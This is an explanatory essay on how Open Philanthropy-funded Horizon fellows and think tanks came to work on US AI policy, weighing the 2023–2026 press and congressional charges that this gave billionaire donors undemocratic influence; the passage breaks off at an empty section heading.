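# Philanthropic funding of AI policy fellowships and think tanks: the charge of undemocratic influence

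## What is the charge, and why do outsiders pay for AI expertise in government?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Among other causes, it has funded think tanks that study artificial intelligence, and since 2022 it has helped pay for AI specialists to work for a year or two in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics say that a billionaire has in effect bought influence over how public rules are written. Defenders answer that Congress lacks people who understand the technology and that somebody has to supply them.

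In 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, had a fellow in his office who had come straight from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Blumenthal had just proposed a licensing system that would require companies to get government permission to develop advanced AI. Fellows work in a government office or think tank for a limited time while an outside body pays them, and a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy paid this fellow's salary. Politico reported on more than a dozen such fellows that October. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) retold the story in Fortune and added that the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI each had a fellow too.

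The accusation persists, but it has changed somewhat. In 2023, critics feared that talk of long-term dangers would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology firms. By September 2026, Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, was relaying complaints on Fox News about a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism" behind new regulation. The same donors are therefore accused both of helping the industry avoid rules and of imposing too many on it. Each complaint might be right about a different set of rules, but they can't both be complete accounts of the donors' influence.

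### The donors and the cause

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They work closely with Open Philanthropy instead. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Besides AI, it funds global health, animal rights and the effective altruism community itself, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

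Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, where money and effort do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or human extinction. The rough argument is that even a modest chance of so large a loss outweighs most ordinary problems, and that few people were working on the risk. People can hold this view sincerely, but many who work on AI think it is badly wrong, which is part of why it matters who pays the advisers.

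Open Philanthropy was candid about the connection. In its 2021 call for the first class of fellows, it described managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology as a top priority and predicted that US government policy would shape those effects. It therefore wanted to help people "interested in our priority areas" try out policy careers. Seeking people with those interests is not a neutral search for technical talent, though it falls some way short of telling fellows what to think.

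### What fellows and think tanks do

A fellow in Congress does much the same work as any other policy aide. The 2021 call listed researching issues, educating members and colleagues, preparing for hearings, building coalitions and drafting legislation. Work in a federal agency involves more analysis, briefing and coordination between offices. Think tanks are less directly involved in government decisions. They publish research and brief policymakers, and a junior fellow there may spend most of the time assisting on someone else's project or organising events. In each case the fellow works full time for the host office, meaning the congressional office, agency or think tank that has agreed to take them.

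The programme soon moved into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), which selects, trains and pays the fellows and helps them find a host. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, gave the fullest early defence of the idea in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He argued that companies alone should not govern important technologies, so government needs independent expertise, which it struggles to get. Pay is one reason, but he put more weight on the cultural gap between AI engineers and government hiring managers, which keeps people who would suit each other from meeting. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to fellows and their hosts, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

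Outside groups funded congressional staff before Open Philanthropy did. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has long run a fellowship of this kind, and so has TechCongress, which places technologists with members of both parties. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists one 2026 fellow working on AI regulation for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and another working on AI for Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican.

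Demand for such people looks strong. According to Open Philanthropy's call, 100 offices were interested in 30 of the Association's congressional fellows in 2019, and TechCongress received seven placement offers for every fellow it selected in 2020. But the offices pay no salary for these advisers, so the figures do not measure how many would have hired the same person out of their own budgets.

### Why Congress is short of experts

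Still, the shortage is real. In a 2016 survey, 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that cites the survey, blames decades of cuts that Congress made to its own staff and support agencies, and gives examples of the results. In 2009 Congress passed a law to digitise medical records but overlooked how hospitals would transfer them to one another, which slowed a $30 billion programme. In 2016 legislators drafted a bill that would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption on phones. Members who lack neutral advice also rely on one-sided material from outside, some of it from groups that large political donors support. A critic could count Open Philanthropy's grantees among those groups, so this last point can also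 be used to support the charge.

AI has made the shortage more visible. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, told Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him knowing only that the boss "wants to do something on AI". Offices without an expert rely on company briefings. Hammond's example was Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but also earns its revenue from selling them, so it has a financial interest in the rules on chip sales.

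Senators made nearly the same complaint sixty years ago. Edward Bartlett told the Senate in 1963 that committees weighing a scientific programme too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Others worried that Congress had to trust the executive branch's experts. Congress eventually responded by creating the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* covers the agency's history.

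That office's design matters because it is the obvious public alternative to a private fellowship. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that set its policies and appointed its director. The office could begin an assessment only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. Its assessments were meant to inform debate without recommending specific policies. In a little over two decades, it produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

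It also had critics from early on. Some said its assessments took too long to keep pace with legislation, and others said some assessments were biased or served a narrow group in Congress. The most damaging complaint was that other bodies, such as the General Accounting Office (Congress's auditor, now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), could do the same work. In 1995 a Republican majority that wanted smaller government stopped the funding. That saved $22 million a year and ended all 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). By comparison, GAO received $589 million in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law but has no money or staff. The House voted $6 million to revive it in 2019, but the final budget did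 not include the money.

GAO has taken over part of the job. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated science and technology team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) describes the team's growth from 49 staff in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, the 32 assessments produced over that period, and a service that can review a draft bill in as little as a day. By its own assessment, GAO has "substantially closed" the gaps that an outside review found in 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The team's future is not secure. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that GAO's budget had been flat since 2024 and that even the requested increase would leave the whole agency with 10.2 percent fewer staff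 than at the end of fiscal year 2024. A draft bill from July 2026, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would make the science team permanent by law.

The office's old budget comes to about $45 million a year in today's money. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has long argued for reviving the office, thinks a proper replacement would now cost closer to $100 million a year. That is one analyst's estimate, but even if he is off by half, the sum is tiny beside federal spending. Kosar says Congress doesn't fund a replacement because voters already think it has too many staff, and few members want to argue otherwise.

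The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment seems to explain only part of why the fellowships exist. GAO's science team is now not much smaller than the old office was when it closed, and congressional offices still want fellows. A revived office would supply assessments that carefully avoid recommendations, but not a colleague who can draft the bill. A closer public substitute would be money for members and committees to hire such people themselves. Kosar asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could simply hire. Zwetsloot largely agrees. He said in 2023 that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution and that government needs the capacity in-house.

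### Five claims inside one charge

The shortage explains why a Senate office accepts a fellow. It does not explain why a funder offers one, or whether the public should mind. Here the accusation has to come apart, because people who make it usually assert several things at once. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", words that the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) quotes. That one phrase holds an allegation about who got in, another about what they changed, and a third about who profited. There are five claims altogether:

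1. The funder gained access: people it paid for worked where officials make AI policy.
2. The funder, or AI companies allied with it, stood to profit.
3. Policy changed as a result, so that some order, bill or law would have read differently without the money.
4. Attention to catastrophic risk pushed other harms from AI aside.
5. The influence was illegitimate, even if everyone obeyed the law and meant well.

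Staff lists and grant records can settle the claim about access, and investment records can largely settle the one about profit. The claim that policy changed is much harder to settle, because it depends on what an office would have done without its fellow. No document could settle the last claim, that the influence is undemocratic, because the answer depends on what one thinks democracy requires.

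Any of these can be true while another is false. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes the case of Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The bill leaned towards the views of many effective altruists, who favour limits on chip exports to China. The fellow clearly had access, but Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and a senator worried about China might well have written it anyway.

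Suppose the office had answered, and the fellow had drafted every line of the bill. The money would then have changed policy, but we still wouldn't know whether Moskovitz or any AI company gained from it. If instead the fellow had never worked on the bill and nobody had profited, someone who thinks private donors should not pay the people who advise senators would object just as much.

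## What did the 2023–2024 reporting show?

Much of what critics say about the fellows goes back to a single article, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023. In it, Brendan Bordelon named the offices where Horizon's fellows worked and traced their pay to Open Philanthropy. Horizon, Open Philanthropy and the offices that replied to him did not deny the placements, and his list has held up. He had much less evidence for his suggestion that the fellows were helping to write AI law.

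### The placements

Bordelon worked from documents, interviews and the biographies on Horizon's own website. He also had photographs from the AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of technology executives, researchers and senators that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held in September 2023. These were the placements he reported, with the hosts' replies:

| Host | What Bordelon documented | What the host told him |
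|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) | An AI fellow, who attended the forum | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) | An AI fellow, who attended the forum | No reply to several requests |
| Senator Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) | A biosecurity fellow | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and works mainly on biotechnology |
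| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | An AI fellow, previously at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | An AI fellow | The fellow works on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | An AI fellow, whom the committee later hired | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |
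| Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State | Current or former fellows | No reply reported |
| RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and other think tanks | Fellows listed on Horizon's website | RAND and CSET said funders do not control their research |

Readers mostly remembered that Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's chief allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. But Young's fellow was mostly helping him with his seat on a national commission on biotechnology. The Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full time, so Horizon had presumably stopped paying that salary. Bordelon reported both facts far down in his article. He did not say what the fellows in the three departments did.

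His evidence on the funding was good for the first class of fellows, for which Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022. It was weaker for the class that started in summer 2023, because neither organisation would say how much Open Philanthropy had given since. Later figures suggest he was right. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

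Open Philanthropy also gave far larger sums directly to think tanks. Bordelon listed $15.5 million to RAND in spring 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, and two grants to CSET totaling $97 million. The Center for a New American Security, a smaller think tank, had received several grants, including one specifically for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Most of the money in the article therefore went to people who publish research under their own names, with only a small part going to people working in Senate offices.

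### From a desk to a bill

Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He cited a web page on which Open Philanthropy said that fellows would draft legislation and educate members of Congress, but this is evidence only of what the funder expected them to do. The photographs from Schumer's forum are better evidence because few people could get in, though aides go to such meetings to take notes as well as to advise. Bordelon identified no bill, clause or memo that a fellow had written, and he quoted no fellow.

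The hosts' replies are therefore the closest thing to testimony about the fellows' work, but the hosts had a stake in the answer. No senator wants voters to think that an outsider writes the bills. Heinrich's reply would be true of almost any aide. Young's office and the Commerce Committee gave more specific answers, which another reporter could check. Still, the Commerce fellow's work was not wholly unconnected to AI, because the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds American chip factories and research, includes several provisions on AI research. The House Science Committee conceded the most, acknowledging that its fellow worked on AI, towards aims that included "promoting innovation and American competitiveness". Those don't sound like the aims of someone trying to slow the technology down, though a committee would probably describe its work that way whoever did the drafting.

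Blumenthal's office looked the most suspicious because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt the kind of licensing that Blumenthal was now proposing. His spokesperson said only that the senator makes his own decisions and puts consumers ahead of industry. The spokesperson may have refused to say more because a fellow wrote half the framework, or because the office never discusses its staff. Bordelon did not name Blumenthal's co-sponsor, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, among the fellows' hosts, so Hawley seems to have come to support licensing without a Horizon fellow in his office.

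The clearest attempt to shape legislation in the article came from a think tank researcher rather than a fellow. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was not final. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for AI research that month. RAND said its rules stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and Alstott had stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report. Bordelon did not establish whether any of the 40 staff used the proposal.

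Two ethics specialists considered the fellowships improper regardless of what the fellows had written. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects in which their backers stand to gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a nominally separate foundation.

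Skaggs's worry about concealment seems about half right. Horizon's site carried the fellows' biographies, where Bordelon found the OpenAI connection. Open Philanthropy also listed fellows by name on its site, along with the branch of government each would join. But a lobbyist or constituent meeting a Senate aide would not normally know to check these pages, and outsiders could not tell how much of Horizon's budget still came from its first funder.

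### What the funder and Horizon answered

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, stressed its distance from Horizon. He said Horizon first ran the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, until it could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows itself. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing them. Bordelon said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. The two accounts can both be true, because a funder that hires consultants to build a programme and then pays for the first class has created it in most senses of the word, even if it never picks a fellow.

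Zwetsloot denied any policy goals and said that Horizon neither steers fellows to particular offices nor screens applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon contrasted this with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, the funder said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", much as it had in its 2021 call, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By the time of the article, Horizon's page about the programme no longer included the wording about shared interests.

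The fellows' later work is a better guide than recruitment language, and it is mixed. The examples Horizon gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy included auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa, neither of which has much to do with human extinction. Horizon chose these examples itself, so they show that the work varies but not what is typical. The Washington Examiner found that some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

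Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant. He called the figure "in flux" because it depended on how many fellows and hosts would extend for another year. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what portion of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Giving a rough figure would have done them little harm, and without one their claim of independence was harder to believe. Levine did reject the idea that money drove the donors or their grantees, despite the links to OpenAI and Anthropic that Bordelon had described.

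### The series after October

By December, Bordelon had turned to RAND and its part in Executive Order 14110. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter, asked him whether the effort was altruism or disguised industry lobbying. Bordelon didn't think it had to be one or the other. Even critics, he said, believed that most of the people involved were sincere about existential risk. He understood that the grants often came with few conditions beyond a subject area. But the volume of money bothered him, because it made the funder hard to refuse and made doubters in think tanks reluctant to speak on the record. This claim is subtler than the charge of a takeover of Washington, and perhaps more plausible, but it is very hard to check because the main witnesses would not be quoted.

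Late that month, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* returned to the three Senate offices and reported that more than half a dozen sceptical researchers thought the network was skewing the debate on AI safety. It now described the fellows as part of a "dense network" of government staff with "hundreds of millions" of effective altruist dollars behind it. Bordelon's October figures don't support that sum for staff. Horizon's first class cost nearly $3 million. Adding everything he listed for RAND and CSET brings the total to about $115 million, almost all of it for think tanks.

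The next article had firmer evidence, because American lobbyists must register and report their spending. In February 2024, Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. The Center for AI Policy wanted the law to hold developers liable for severe harms, require permits for high-risk systems, and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, said that AI's risks were still neglected while the technology raced ahead.

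The article made the fellowships look different in hindsight, because some of the same money was now funding groups that openly demanded legislation. But the Center for AI Safety's lobbyists don't report to the senators who host Horizon fellows, and the center has no authority over the fellows. The shared funding is a reason to ask what the fellows were doing, but it doesn't show what that was.

In March the story moved to the executive branch. Dana Kennedy's article in the New York Post on 8 March 2024 had the title *Revealed: 'Effective Altruism' Movement Secretly Placing Followers at Heart of Biden's White House*. Senator Ted Cruz summarised it in a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024) to the National Science Foundation. In his account, Moskovitz was using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to pay "his fellows" for AI work in the Commerce and Defense departments and on the National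 Security Council. Of those three, only Defense was on Bordelon's list. (An IPA assignment is a temporary federal post for someone who stays on the payroll of a university, nonprofit or similar body.)

"His fellows" leaves out the grantmaker and the nonprofit between the donor and the employee. Sometimes the donor's money does not pay the employee's salary at all. The Washington Examiner later obtained the papers for Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher who joined Biden's White House on an IPA assignment. Georgetown University paid his salary, and the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month. Cruz named none of the people Kennedy wrote about, so Buchanan may not have been among them. But his case shows that taxpayers can cover the salary of an official who comes from a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy.

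### How a few facts travelled

Other outlets soon repeated the October article's claims without its qualifications. A day after it appeared, Miguel (2023) wrote in The New American's *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* that the fellows had been "strategically placed" and that companies were stoking fear of AI to help "their bottom line". Bordelon had reported the second claim as a fear among critics and had included Zwetsloot's denial of the first. The Daily Caller News Foundation listed the Senate offices again and added that Moskovitz and Tuna give overwhelmingly to Democrats. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly", but she reported no new facts about the fellows.

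Two years later, Tani's Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) described the finding as being about fellows in "Senate Democratic offices", but two of the four senators were Republicans. Across Congress, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones.

Bordelon's original article contained at least one mistake. It said the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in the federal government. The act covers federal agencies, while senators and committees take fellows under Congress's own rules. Lazzaro repeated the error within four days, as did the Washington Examiner in November 2025.

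That Examiner article repeated Stretton's remark about a conflict of interest, Zwetsloot's reply and Bordelon's description of RAND's chief executive as a "luminary". All three came from Politico's 2023 reporting, but the article didn't name Politico, so readers could take them for new. It did add details about fellows' daily work that Bordelon's article had lacked, drawn from Horizon's own profiles. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". Another had researched export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces them.

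Cruz made the most official use of the reporting. On 1 July 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he sent similar letters to the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department and the Transportation Department. He cited Bordelon's October article in each, and in the letter to the foundation it was his only source for the "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were serving their funders. Cruz wrote to none of the departments on Bordelon's list, which were Defense, Homeland Security and State. Of the four bodies he wrote to, only Commerce appears in Cruz's, Bordelon's or Kennedy's account of the placements.

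Cruz was also suspicious because agencies had met the 180-day deadlines in Executive Order 14110 after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He asked who had done the work, and answered that it "may" have been people on IPA assignments. It may also have been existing staff with extra duties, a possibility he mentioned earlier in the letter.

The Senate Commerce Committee gave its press release a bolder title, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on 9 July that Cruz was probing "tech money" behind Biden's AI staff. The two funders Cruz had named were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Both are individual donors who made their fortunes in technology companies, and the press release's title does not address whether their giving serves such a company. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner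 quoted Cruz's letter as criticism of such hiring, and that quotation traces back to the same Politico footnote.

Cruz was right that Congress could not tell which people on IPA assignments were connected to AI or Open Philanthropy. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders could not look up who was working where. The National Science Foundation alone had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions, without disclosing in its budget request which organisations the people came from. Most of them presumably had no connection to AI or Open Philanthropy.

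Some of the wider accusation comes from other sources. A week after Bordelon's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had recently appeared in the capital, most of them linked to effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. David Sacks, an investor who became an adviser to President Trump, used her research when he denounced a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks was arguing that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, a claim that the placement of fellows in Senate offices neither supports nor refutes.

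By September 2026, criticism had shifted to the effective altruism movement itself. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described attacks on the movement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and by a senior Pentagon official who called its ideology "dangerous". In a Politico poll from about the same time, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

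### Objections from effective altruists

According to Tani, the Politico series bothered Open Philanthropy, which has since hired more political communications staff and changed its name. Many effective altruists thought Bordelon had written in bad faith. They objected mostly to the framing and did not dispute the list of placements.

One complaint was that Bordelon held critics to a lower standard than defenders. Levine had argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Bordelon immediately countered that many experts disagreed, then quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who mocked the movement's message and asserted that limits would favour today's leaders. The complaint is fair for that passage, but earlier in the article Deborah Raji, an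 AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did give an argument for the critics' view. She said that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench them.

Effective altruists had a stronger complaint about how Bordelon covered the risk itself. His October reporting included Venkatasubramanian's questions about the basis for the claims of catastrophe and how likely they were to come true, but none of the movement's extensive writing on those questions. Bordelon shared his sources' scepticism. In December he told Schreckinger that there was "just not enough evidence" for some of the fears about the most advanced systems.

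The charge of bad faith is less convincing. Bordelon covered many kinds of technology lobbying, and in December 2023 he reported that large technology companies were also helping to pay for AI staff in Congress. Some effective altruists defended him on roughly these grounds. They also accepted that it was reasonable to report the investments, board seats and marriage connecting Open Philanthropy with AI companies. Among other things, they questioned whether Horizon would look at all unusual beside the other foundations and companies that court Congress. The October article does little to answer that question. Venkatasubramanian compared Horizon's backers with Schmidt, and it was Levine and Zwetsloot who brought up TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

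## How do the fellowships choose, pay and place people, and who funds them?

In 2021, the people who set up the first fellowships wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name Technology Policy Fellowship, that the training, help with finding a host and target offices would closely resemble those of the older fellowships run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The one difference they mentioned in choosing fellows was that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity.

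Horizon still runs the fellowship on that model, so a critic who accepts TechCongress but objects to Horizon needs to show that Horizon's selection or funding is different.

### One fellow's route

Applicants for Horizon's 2027 class had to apply by 30 August 2026 and choose one of three tracks: Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. According to Horizon's call, available as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants first submit written answers, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

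Fellows can keep their jobs at first, while they train part-time from January to March. The training covers how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of technology policy specialists. Most of the first class spent about seven hours a week on the training for eight weeks.

In April and May she looks for a host. She decides which offices to approach, while Horizon introduces her, comments on her applications and helps her prepare for interviews. Horizon says that most fellows get several offers and nearly all find a place. In the first class, fellows on the think tank and executive tracks had to leave the programme if they found no host within two months. Offices can turn fellows down, so it is a bit inaccurate to say that donors plant people in them. But Horizon chooses the pool that the offices pick from,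 and it makes the introductions.

Horizon starts paying her when the placement begins. She gets $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Junior fellows, who can only go to think tanks, get a base salary of $78,000. In 2023 the two salaries were $105,000 and $70,000, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that paying too much would attract people unwilling to live on government salaries afterwards. The 2027 class is the first with senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience and start at $190,000. That is more than the $175,000 Zwetsloot earned in 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings. Perhaps nobody with that much experience in AI would come for less, but his earlier concern about paying too much seems to apply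 to senior fellows too.

Once a fellow starts, the host directs and supervises all her work. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon only catches up with fellows occasionally, to offer support or career guidance. Open Philanthropy originally kept a little more control. Under its 2021 call, a second term needed the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. It could in principle have used this power to reward fellows whose work it liked, though there is no sign that it did.

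The Horizon Institute for Public Service says that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. In a 2025 notice, it put the figure at 100 percent, but that included people who went on to graduate programmes. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, also found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. Horizon had placed more than 50 people at the time.

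These figures don't measure how many fellows would have gone into policy anyway. People who apply for a fellowship in Washington mostly want to work there. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision, which is some evidence, but the evaluators thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the first class, of whom ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. By early 2026 Horizon claimed more than 100 placements in a job advert on Mediabistro, *Program Director, Talent*. Horizon's calls for applications don't include a class size, but 100 people over four annual classes would average about 25 per class. The Washington Examiner counted 15 fellows in congressional offices by late 2025, which suggests that Congress is still a small part of the programme,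 though it gets most of the attention.

### What applicants had to write

The best evidence on early selection is the 2021 application form. According to forum comments by Technology Policy Fellowship, applicants were asked to propose one policy on AI, biosecurity or a related technology that the US government should pursue, and to explain in up to 200 words how their plans fit Open Philanthropy's aims for technology's effects on society.

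An applicant could answer that honestly without believing that AI threatens humanity. Someone worried about biased hiring software, for example, also cares about the societal impacts of technology. But someone who thought Open Philanthropy had its priorities wrong would have found the 200-word answer awkward to write. When the funder and Horizon denied in 2023 that they screened for beliefs about long-term AI risk, they may have been right in a narrow sense, since the form had no question about that belief, though it did have one about something that tends to go with it.

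The wording then softened. In its August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy expressed an interest in catastrophic risks but also welcomed other views. Horizon's 2026 and 2027 calls for applicants no longer mention those risks, and they don't mention Open Philanthropy. In the 2026 call, which appeared on an effective altruism website as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon said it wanted people "passionate about making a difference" and put attitude, abilities and knowledge ahead of formal credentials. The 2027 call is similar.

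That is a real change in what Horizon asks for, but outsiders can't tell whether it has changed whom Horizon picks, because they can't see how it scores applications. Where Horizon advertises also affects who applies. The effective altruism website listed the fellowship under AI safety, information security and biosecurity, and another notice, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about catastrophic AI risk. University careers offices now circulate Horizon's calls for applications too, which should bring in applicants who have never heard of effective altruism.

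### Agreement without instructions

Fellows can end up thinking alike without anyone telling them what to think or selecting them for their beliefs. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten qualified people puts catastrophic risk first, and that these people are five times as likely as everyone else to hear of the fellowship and apply. They would make up about 36 percent of applicants. Suppose also that the selectors never ask about beliefs but prefer applicants with research projects, policy writing or serious self-study on AI, all of which Horizon lists as signs of expertise. If that makes the people who put catastrophic risk first one and a half times as likely to get in as other applicants, they would make up about 45 percent of the class.

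Training could add to this, because whoever picks the guest speakers helps decide which questions seem serious or naive, and fellows new to policy have little to compare the speakers' views with. The first class also met regularly with each other and with senior policy figures during their placements.

The network probably matters more, because it lasts longer. A fellow's next job may well come through people she met at Horizon, and some of the likely employers also depend on Open Philanthropy's money. Horizon's 2025 notice listed the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which received part of an Open Philanthropy gift in October 2023, among the places alumni had gone. Someone who hopes to study or work at such a place might not admit that she finds the talk of extinction silly, even if everyone there would be happy to hear it.

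The host office also influences fellows, though, and its aims may differ from the fellowship's. The first class had fewer than 60 hours of remote training, then worked full-time for a host office for six months or a year. A fellow whose senator wants to speed up AI development will spend the placement helping to do that, and may come to agree with the senator.

Finding out which of these effects is real would require surveying applicants about AI risk before selection and comparing the people Horizon accepted with equally qualified people it turned down. A difference between the two groups' views would suggest a selection effect. Surveying the fellows again in March, after training, and a year or two later would show whether they had changed their views. Surveying applicants who narrowly missed a place at the same times would help show whether the fellows would have changed their views anyway.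 TechCongress fellows in similar offices would be a useful second comparison. Horizon could do most of this itself, since it already has the applications, but nobody seems to have published such a survey.

The existing evidence is much thinner. An unnamed source close to Horizon, who had socialised with the fellows, told the Washington Examiner that they held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The essays in which fellows criticise the apocalyptic arguments are better evidence, because anyone can read them. They show that the fellows don't all hold the same views, though a class could still lean heavily one way.

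### What the grants paid for

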